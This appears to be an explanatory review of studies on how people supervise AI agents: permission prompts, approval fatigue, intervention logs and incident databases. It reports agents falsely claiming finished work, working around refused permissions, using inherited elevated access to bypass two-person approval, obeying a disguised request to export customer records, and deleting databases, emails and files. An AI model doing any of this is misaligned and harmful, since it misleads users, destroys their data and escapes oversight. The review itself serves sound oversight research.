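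Errors in the answer key can make an agent look overconfident. An earlier study found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration was better on these than on the full set, because the benchmark no longer marked some correct work as wrong. But with so few tasks, and fewer failures as agents improve, estimates of discrimination on τ-bench are probably imprecise.

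### When the agent says it has finished

In everyday use, agents often report that a task is complete without giving a confidence level. How much this tells the user depends on how often the agent admits failure. Suppose the coding agent reports every successful migration as complete, and admits a share a of its failures. When it says a migration is complete, the chance that this is true is:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − a))

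Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports all of those successes correctly. If it never admits failure, a reported success has a 70% chance of being real, so the user learns nothing from the report beyond the agent's success rate. If it admits half its failures, the chance rises to 82%, and if it admits 90%, to 96%. A user who checks only when the agent admits a problem will miss every failure that it reports as a success.

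Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, not their users, so their study does not show whether people would notice a false report. People acted even on the random forecasts in the first navigation study, which is a reason for concern. But each participant received only about four of these forecasts and so had little chance to learn that they were worthless. A programmer can also inspect a finished migration, though this takes time, and the experienced users Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought severe failures were harder to notice.

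### Self-assessment or track record?

An agent's self-assessment has the same blind spots as the agent. If the agent corrupts data without detecting the error, it will report success. A track record can include that failure if someone checked the data. But a track record covers only past tasks, while a robot can use simulation to assess its proficiency on a map it has never crossed. Like a behaviour summary, a track record should give a separate success rate for each kind of task.

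In the first navigation study, how well the robot drove had a large effect on people's trust, but its forecasts had no significant effect. Experience with an agent may therefore influence trust more than the agent's claims do. However, the difference between good and erratic driving was very large. The study also did not show anyone a written track record, which might be less persuasive than watching the robot drive.

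A track record can also help users decide how much to believe the agent's self-assessments. Suppose the coding agent always claims 90% confidence in its migrations but succeeds on only 70%. A user who watches ten migrations has about a 15% chance of seeing nine or more succeed, which would seem to confirm the claim. Over 50 migrations, the chance of seeing at least 45 succeed is less than 1%. One user might take months to see 50 migrations, but a developer could combine results from many users and show the actual success rate beside the agent's claim.

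The user could then read "90%" as 70%. This correction would work until an update changed either the agent's success rate or how it reports its confidence. It would not help the user find the failed migrations, because the agent reports the same confidence for every migration.

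## What do users of today's AI agents base their judgements on?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what participants saw. People who use commercial agents have to find their own evidence on the screen, such as file changes, logs, test results and requests for permission. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners which of these they rely on. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August, most at large companies and half in Sweden, and then surveyed 115 practitioners. The interviewees mostly used coding agents such as Claude Code.

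### How well do practitioners understand their agents?

In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agent does, 24.3% said they partly did, and 0.9% said they did not. In the interviews, almost half described partial or no understanding.

Both figures are self-reports, and nobody tested what these people knew. The format may explain some of the difference, because survey respondents only had to pick an answer, while interviewees talked for half an hour or more and had time to notice gaps in their knowledge. The groups also differed in experience. About a fifth of the survey respondents had worked in IT for at least 16 years, compared with none of the interviewees, and about a fifth had used AI assistants for more than two years, compared with only one interviewee. With so few interviewees, the difference could also be due to chance. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing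 the two groups directly.

Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents used "full understanding" in a modest sense. Of the same 115 people, 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim, so at least 41 people both claimed full understanding and had this doubt. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Many survey respondents may also have meant only that they understood the output.

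### Shortcuts for checking the work

Practitioners mostly judge an agent by its work. In the survey, 73.9% said they review its changes themselves, 67.0% read its logs or *reasoning trace* (a running account of what it is doing and why), and 39.1% check with another tool or agent. One interviewee steps in when the agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes.

Reading everything takes time, so people use shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes several, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at the same technology company as the researchers, so the shortcuts may partly reflect that company's habits.

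- *The plan*: Some developers review the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan. A plan can show whether the agent understood the task, but not what it then did.
- *Passing tests*: Some accept code because it passes its tests. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, both may contain the same mistake.
- *A quick look*: Developers skim summaries and the names of functions. This can reveal a missing file or an unnecessary function, but probably not a subtle bug.
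- *A long run*: Some treat an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent has lost its way. This gives no warning of a mistake the agent makes quickly.
- *Agreement*: One developer gives two agents the same prompt and is more confident if their answers match.

How much a user can learn from the two agents' agreement depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time about whether a database migration is safe. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of migrations and are right about 94% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

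Users know that these checks can fail. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent consults its user, 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

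### When do people look more closely?

Salerno and colleagues found that 70.1% of survey respondents pay more attention when work is important or risky, and 31.8% step back once an agent has performed reliably. Because of limited time, fatigue or too much information, 42.1% sometimes skip reasoning traces or stop reading them early. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything", and that they would test the result and ship it if it worked.

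These habits roughly follow the earlier rule for when a check is worth making. Higher stakes make a failure more harmful, a good record lowers the estimated chance of one, and a deadline makes the time for each check harder to spare. Checking less under time pressure can therefore be reasonable, although the pressure doesn't make the agent any more likely to be right.

Relying on an agent's good record is riskier when its tasks vary. For example, a user who relaxes after watching a coding agent complete 20 routine steps has learned almost nothing about how well it handles migrations.

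### Four cues for granting permission

Agents often show a *permission prompt*, a request for the user's approval before a single action. Salerno and colleagues found that people decide mainly by the scope of the action, its risk, whether it fits the task, and how familiar they are with the agent. The 107 survey respondents who answered these questions gave the following answers:

| Cue | Response | Share |
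|---|---|---|
| Scope | More likely to allow access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| Scope | More likely to allow actions in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Risk | More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| Risk | Less likely to allow the agent to delete files | 69.2% |
| Risk | Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Risk | Would never give the agent administrator rights | 56.1% |
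| Task fit | Less likely to allow a request that does not match the task | 67.3% |
| Familiarity | More likely to allow a tool or vendor they trust from experience or reputation | 57.0% |

Scope and risk mostly determine how much harm a mistake could do, not how likely the agent is to make one. A user may sensibly let a poor agent read a folder but refuse to give an excellent one administrator rights. So a refusal like user C's need not mean that the user thinks the agent is bad at its job.

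Familiarity can be evidence of proficiency if it comes from watching the agent do similar work. But people also get used to permission requests, and seeing the same request many times doesn't show that the agent uses the permission well. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about these requests over time, and one interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked similar.

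Task fit is a useful cue because users know what they asked for, even if they know little about the agent. If an agent asks to read payroll records while renaming a function, it has probably misunderstood something. Wu and colleagues found that people's most common reasons for intervening concerned task fit: the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than the user requested (51%). Only 34% cited an agent being about to run a risky or destructive command. The figures don't show how often each problem occurred, so this last one may be lower simply because risky commands are rarer.

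A permission prompt may not contain enough information for users to judge whether a request fits the task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. Another refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

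These rules are also self-reported, and people may not apply them to every prompt. Wu and colleagues found that even many careful code reviewers often approve actions without looking closely.

### What do first-time users notice?

Practitioners can at least read code. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studied 31 people in the United States who often used chatbots but had never used an agent. They tried two commercial agents from 2025, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, which can browse the web and control a computer. Each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks while thinking aloud. The tasks were to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do, and participants generally completed them.

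Many participants did not know what to expect from the agent. Some described only the first step, intending to give the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. One participant expected to have to supply material for the slides and was pleased when the agent did the research. Another asked for slides about bats and got pictures with little text, which would have suited only someone who could already talk about bats.

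Users were also unsure when to take over. Both agents have a "Take Over" control that lets the user operate the agent's computer and then hand it back. Operator used it to ask people to sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Others wanted a pause or stop button for when the agent went wrong.

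Fourteen of the 31 participants encountered at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people did not realise that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their own computer's security settings or themselves. Someone who does not notice a failure, or blames it on something else, has no reason to think less of the agent.

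Despite these problems, participants gave the agents good scores on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about ease of use that runs from 0 to 100:

| Task | Operator | Manus | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 | 0.043 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 | 0.184 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 | 0.012 |

Shome and colleagues think both the good scores and the problems are real. They suggest that novelty may have made people generous, and that the problems would matter more with longer use or harder tasks. The questionnaire also does not cover whether the agent's answers are right. Manus gave one participant descriptions of courses that did not exist, and a wrong answer like this can be as easy to get as a correct one.

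The scores did reflect some failures. Operator's lowest score was for making slides, where presentation websites frequently blocked it. Averaging across tasks would hide this low score, because both agents would get about 81. The comparisons are rough because only nine to 13 people used each agent for each task, and seven people did the same task with both.

### Why did students regret sending an email?

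Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked whether people trust the same agent differently on different tasks. They studied 20 computer science undergraduates at one US university, who knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can write files, run commands and send messages. After each task they rated, from 1 to 5, how well it had done, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

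| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Success | Trust | Should ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | Low | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

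Students wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with every other task except the schedule. Neither high stakes alone nor privacy explains this. The graded assignment had the highest stakes but got ratings much like those of the low-stakes tasks, and the researchers rated it the same as the email for privacy.

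Pochampally and colleagues think the email stood out because it was irreversible and reached another person. They also classed the assignment as irreversible, but there the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting. The email was the only task in which the agent itself took an irreversible action, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of involving someone else, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order.

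All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview. The researchers call this reaction *delegation regret*, meaning that a user regrets that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the work well. One student thought it risky to let the agent send an email unchecked "but it did a good job with the information provided".

There is fairly good evidence that students objected to more than the quality of the email. They were asked for the most confusing or risky part of the task, which invites complaints, but they chose what to complain about. Quality may still have played a part, because the email also had the lowest success rating.

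It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the message. These students had authorised the action in general but wanted to approve the actual message. The schedule task is a better example of an agent doing more than its user expected. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

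Users can judge this kind of risk separately from ability. After the tasks, 14 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw as more capable than a normal chatbot and 18 rated it as riskier, so at least 12 gave both ratings.

### Does trust depend on the task or on the person?

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people decide how much to trust an agent separately for each task. A survey by Wu and colleagues seems to contradict this. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while average differences between activities explained only 2.1%.

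The two results are compatible. An activity such as testing can include both harmless and irreversible actions, so the average for that activity may hide the distinction the students made about the email. Developers may also disagree about which activities are safe. If one gives the agent more freedom in testing and another in planning, both distinguish between activities, but their differences cancel out in the average. Such disagreement would be part of the remaining 70.3% of the variation, along with measurement error.

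The students also disagreed with one another, more about when to trust the agent than about when they wanted it to ask permission first. Kendall's W measures how similarly people rank a set of items, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It was 0.20 for trust and 0.44 for wanting the agent to ask first.

### The same cue can mean different things to different users

The practitioners can judge an agent's proficiency from a list of file changes because they can find mistakes in it. Someone who can't read code can tell only that the agent produced something that looks like code. One of Shome and colleagues' participants was surprised that Manus made slides in HTML, the language of web pages, and another felt left out when Operator also used programming tools. Developers can also reach a part of a project that they lack the expertise to judge. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar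 and colleagues shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

Length and detail are weak evidence for everyone. One first-time user called an agent's work "very comprehensive and thorough", but an agent can describe an invented course in as much detail as a real one. Other participants became suspicious when a figure conflicted with their expectations or seemed too good to be true. Comparing figures with expectations is a better test, but it works only if the user already has a rough idea of the answer.

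The cues that made the students want to approve the email are easier for non-experts to judge, because a student doesn't need to know how OpenClaw works to know that an email can't be unsent. This may be why the students and the practitioners drew similar boundaries around irreversible actions despite their different experience. It also means that we can infer little from their caution about how well they could judge the agent's work.

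Users mostly ask for more information about an agent's actions and more control over them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done and 56.1% wanted finer control over its permissions. Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 responses mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned limits on the agent, a clearer view of its actions or ways to undo them. Records and previews would help users notice an agent doing something they didn't want, but users can judge an agent's reliability from its records only if someone also checks the results.

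These studies are better at identifying cues than at measuring how common they are. Eight students noticed the unexpected file, but even if the students had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with anywhere from about 19% to 64% of all such students noticing it. Larger surveys have narrower margins of error, but their respondents are still self-selected, and people who volunteer may have stronger opinions about agents than people who don't. Wu and colleagues surveyed only current users, so they could not learn what had led others to give up on agents.

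People may also not know which cues influence them. Salerno and colleagues based their survey options on what interviewees told them, and few people would volunteer that they trusted an agent because its summary was well written.

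## How often do users step in, and do they catch dangerous actions?

Session logs record what users did, whereas surveys depend on what people notice and remember. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 20 people aged 20 to 30, who each did 20 tasks on real websites with an agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a return flight from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. The agent, a browser extension called CowPilot based on GPT-4o, highlighted each action before taking it, and users could pause it or take over at any time.

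### How people share work with a web agent

Guo and colleagues count an unbroken run of steps by the user as one intervention. Two of their measures are:

intervention intensity = user's steps / agent's steps

handback rate = interventions after which the agent acts again / all interventions

Suppose the agent takes eight steps, the user takes two, the agent takes four more, and the user takes the last one. The intensity is 3/12, or 25%, and the handback rate is 1/2, or 50%. The last intervention lowers the handback rate even though there was nothing left to hand back, so a low rate doesn't always mean the user gave up on the agent.

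The intensity was 21.6% on the shared tasks and 16.1% on the tasks people chose, or roughly one user step for every five or six agent steps. But the paper's step counts are inconsistent. Its text gives 1,476 user steps and 2,748 agent steps, which would make the intensity 54%, while its averages per task imply only about 500 user steps. Participants could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the logs may leave out some of the agent's worst runs.

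Users often stepped in because the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. But they also stepped in to solve captchas, or because their own instructions had left something out. For example, some didn't think to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. An intervention like that doesn't mean the user thinks the agent is bad at its job.

The researchers sorted participants into four styles:

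- *Takeover* users rarely step in, usually do so late, and then tend to finish the task themselves.
- *Hands-on* users step in often and alternate with the agent.
- *Hands-off* users let the agent do nearly everything.
- *Collaborative* users step in selectively and earlier, and consistently hand control back.

The sorting method produces however many groups researchers ask for, and splitting 20 people into four groups leaves an average of five in each. The study is good evidence that people supervise the same agent differently, but weak evidence that there are four types of user.

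Guo and colleagues then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. They report an improvement of 61.4–63.4 percentage points over untrained models, which did very badly. The better of the two, Gemma 27B, went from 23.9% to 85.3% correct. Always predicting "no intervention" also scores 85.3%, because users intervened at only 37 of the 251 test steps. The trained model's scores imply that it predicted 16 interventions and got eight right, so its eight correct predictions were offset by eight false alarms. It still has some ability to distinguish steps where users intervened from steps where they didn't. Its d′, a measure of that ability, is about 1.0, compared with about 0.6 for the best result from a general-purpose model, though with so few interventions that difference could be due to chance.

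Finally, the researchers built such models into the agent, so that it asked for input only when the model predicted the user would step in. Sixteen people rated this version 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original. Only four of them had used both versions, and the researchers didn't measure whether their interventions did more good. A model trained on when people intervene will also learn to replicate their mistakes. If users never notice that an agent has misread a form, the model will predict no intervention, and the agent won't ask about it.

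### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has much larger records. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one user prompt and the work that follows it), compared with 5% for new users.

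In Anthropic's interpretation, people stop approving every action as they gain experience, and instead monitor the agent and step in when necessary. If so, they delegate more without becoming less attentive. The Decoder's news report *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less enthusiastic reading, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even they let about 91% of turns run without interruption.

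The rise could also come from longer runs. Suppose every user, new or experienced, interrupts 1% of the agent's actions. Users will then interrupt 4.9% of turns if the agent takes five actions per turn, and 11.4% if it takes 12. Those lengths match Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), in which prompts from novices set off about five actions each, and prompts from experts about 12. That report rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with Claude Code, so the comparison is loose. Still, the example shows that interruptions per turn could nearly double without users becoming more vigilant.

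The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds over the period Anthropic studied, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These figures combine all users, so experienced users may still have had longer turns than new ones. The longest turns may also get the least attention. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of usage data, found that over 80% of long-running turns had little supervision.

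Some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, but users who have turned off approval prompts have to interrupt. Suppose people see three prompts per turn unless they have turned them all off, and refuse 3% of them, the overall rate Anthropic reported in August. New users would then refuse something in about 7% of turns and experienced users in about 5%. This drop in refusals would offset almost half of the rise in interruptions. With ten prompts per turn, it would offset the whole rise.

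Experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic's comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five or more a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted more from the start. They may also take on more complex tasks, which users interrupt more often. On the most complex tasks, users interrupted in 7.1% of turns, while Claude stopped to ask a question in 16.4%.

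Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have improved, or people may have been watching it less closely. Neither this fall nor the rise among customers shows whether experienced users supervise better, because Anthropic did not report whether the work they interrupted was faulty or how much faulty work they let through.

### Who steers an agent well?

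The June report comes closer to measuring the quality of supervision. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notice when it gets a case wrong.

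A session was a *verified success* if the person seemed to achieve their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or an explicit confirmation. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind and value of work:

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
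| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Knowledge of the task seemed to matter more than working as a programmer. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs.

The link between expertise and success comes partly from how they were measured. Claude rated users as more expert if they corrected it and if they asked it to verify the right things. A user who asks for tests therefore gets a higher expertise rating, and the tests also provide the evidence needed to count a success as verified. This affects the gap in partial success less, but Claude could still have rated a user more highly because the session was going well.

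The results for sessions in trouble have another bias. Evidence of trouble included failed tests and users pushing back on the agent's work. A session therefore counts as a recovery if an expert catches a subtle error and gets it fixed, but it can count as an untroubled success if a novice misses the same error and the tests pass. The report supports the idea that people who know the subject get more from an agent, but it doesn't measure what share of the agent's errors they catch.

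### Ninety-seven approvals in every hundred

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic argues that the high approval rate suggests many people approve prompts by reflex. A third of the practitioners in the earlier survey admitted they had become less careful about such requests.

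A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests. Users may see dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, and carefully reviewing 200 of them at 20 seconds each would take over an hour, much of it wasted if almost every command is safe.

Rejecting a plan also differs from refusing a command. Users know what they want, so they can see when a plan heads in the wrong direction, and changing it is easy because the agent has not started. Many rejections may be requests for a better approach rather than reactions to danger. Still, the 39% figure shows that people who approve nearly every command will say no when they have an opinion about what they are being asked.

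Many users have also reduced the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were extremely broad. About 43% of users had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so users in those sessions weren't asked to approve anything.

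### One dangerous command

To test whether people would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

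Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was about to make this check the default in place of most prompts.

With so many testers, the 95% interval for the refusal rate is narrow, roughly 12% to 16%. It is less certain how well this rate applies to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose, so they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

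Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product and chose what to publish. The article does not include the commands or explain how the vendor chose when to show each one. If the timing was not random, testers who saw the command after 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster.

The most important missing figure is the false-alarm rate, which is how often testers refused ordinary commands. Without it, we can't tell whether people became worse at recognising danger or just more reluctant to stop the agent. The table below uses invented false-alarm rates to show how much this matters.

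| When the command appeared | Dangerous commands refused | Ordinary commands refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
| After 50 prompts, if false alarms stayed the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| After 50 prompts, if false alarms also fell | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |

In the second row, testers can barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones by the end of the session. In the third, they can still tell them apart as well as they could at the start, but they refuse far fewer of both. A break might help the testers in the second row. For those in the third, making dangerous prompts look different from routine ones might be enough to get them to stop and think.

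There is some evidence that harmful actions also get past manual approval in real work. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. This is not the rate for all sessions, because the system flagged only those where something looked wrong. A language model judged how harmful each action was.

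### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that we should expect low refusal rates because of how developers design agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, checking results and anticipating side effects, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. So they fall back on quick habits. The less often they have to intervene, the less they know about what the agent is doing and the less they practice the underlying work, which leaves them poorly prepared when something unusual goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an *irony of automation*.

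Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, a tired user's approval counts as much as a careful user's. Training may then favour confident summaries and simple plans that people approve with little scrutiny, making careful review even rarer. They present this as a possible feedback loop but have not shown that it has happened.

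They propose six groups of remedies:

- *Friction*: Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval rests on.
- *Decision design*: The agent completes a logical unit of work and presents it for review in one batch, and asks for approval only where human judgement matters.
- *Monitoring*: Employers check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
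- *Training*: Users regularly do the work without AI and learn to recognise when their attention is flagging.
- *Scheduling*: Employers enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks.
- *Roles*: The reviewer has the right expertise and does not benefit from approving the agent's work.

The evidence is better for fatigue than for a lasting loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, which fits tiredness or habit but is too quick for people to have forgotten how to read commands. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into older automation and studies of people using AI for other purposes. One of these studies found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about reviewing an agent's commands. In the February data, experienced users interrupted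 more often, which suggests the opposite of a loss of skill, though longer turns could explain it. A proper test would measure the same people's ability to catch errors over months of supervising an agent.

The remedies are mostly untested on agents. Users reject plans much more often than single commands, so batch review is plausible, but nobody has shown that it helps users catch more dangerous actions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Users who resent the extra questions may switch them off, as many Claude Code users did with permission prompts.

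Planted errors are the easiest of these remedies to evaluate, since Anthropic's experiment was in effect a test with one planted error per person. It's hard to judge an individual by one error, though, since someone with a 13.6% chance of catching each error would miss ten in a row about 23% of the time. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person is supposed to authorise as they happen. They answer the objection that better explanations will solve the problem by arguing that users rarely go through explanations in detail, and that a better interface alone can't fully prevent fatigue from approving actions over long sessions.

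*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action when agents take long chains of them. It recommends fixed intervention points based on how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. The agent's reliability should be judged separately for each kind of action.

### When the chance comes too late

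Even an alert user needs time to stop an action. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures into 12 types of breakdown between people and agents. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent was acting highly autonomously in 54 of these.

A Cursor coding agent doing a routine task for the company PocketOS deleted the live database and every backup in about nine seconds. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone sent it a request that looked like routine administration, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. Teaching users to recognise a bad deletion or a suspicious export could have prevented these incidents only if the agents had paused first.

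In other incidents, people had time to step in but no working control. A director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It had deleted over 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the program. She had recognised the failure and decided to intervene, so a study that measured only when she would take over would have scored her response as correct.

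Users sometimes can't see a dangerous action in time to stop it. One person asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. The damage may also be impossible to undo. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

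These incidents help show how interventions fail, but we can't use the counts to estimate how common each problem is. The incident databases collect publicly reported failures, and a database deleted in nine seconds is more likely to make the news than a mistake that a programmer caught in time. Wang and colleagues also missed some incidents. In a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the study, although all 23 fitted the existing types.

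An approval step before an irreversible action would give users time to intervene, but Wang and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. The agent may skip it, the designers may have left it out for the one operation that matters, or users may approve everything by habit. The agent can also inherit the authority of the person it works for. Amazon's Kiro agent took on an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the usual requirement that two people approve a change. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

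When an agent acts as fast as it did in the PocketOS deletion, the user's last chance to prevent the action may be when they decide what access to give the agent. In that case, the agent used an access token issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed it to delete the company's live data. Nothing about the token made this obvious, so even a careful user could have unknowingly granted that power.
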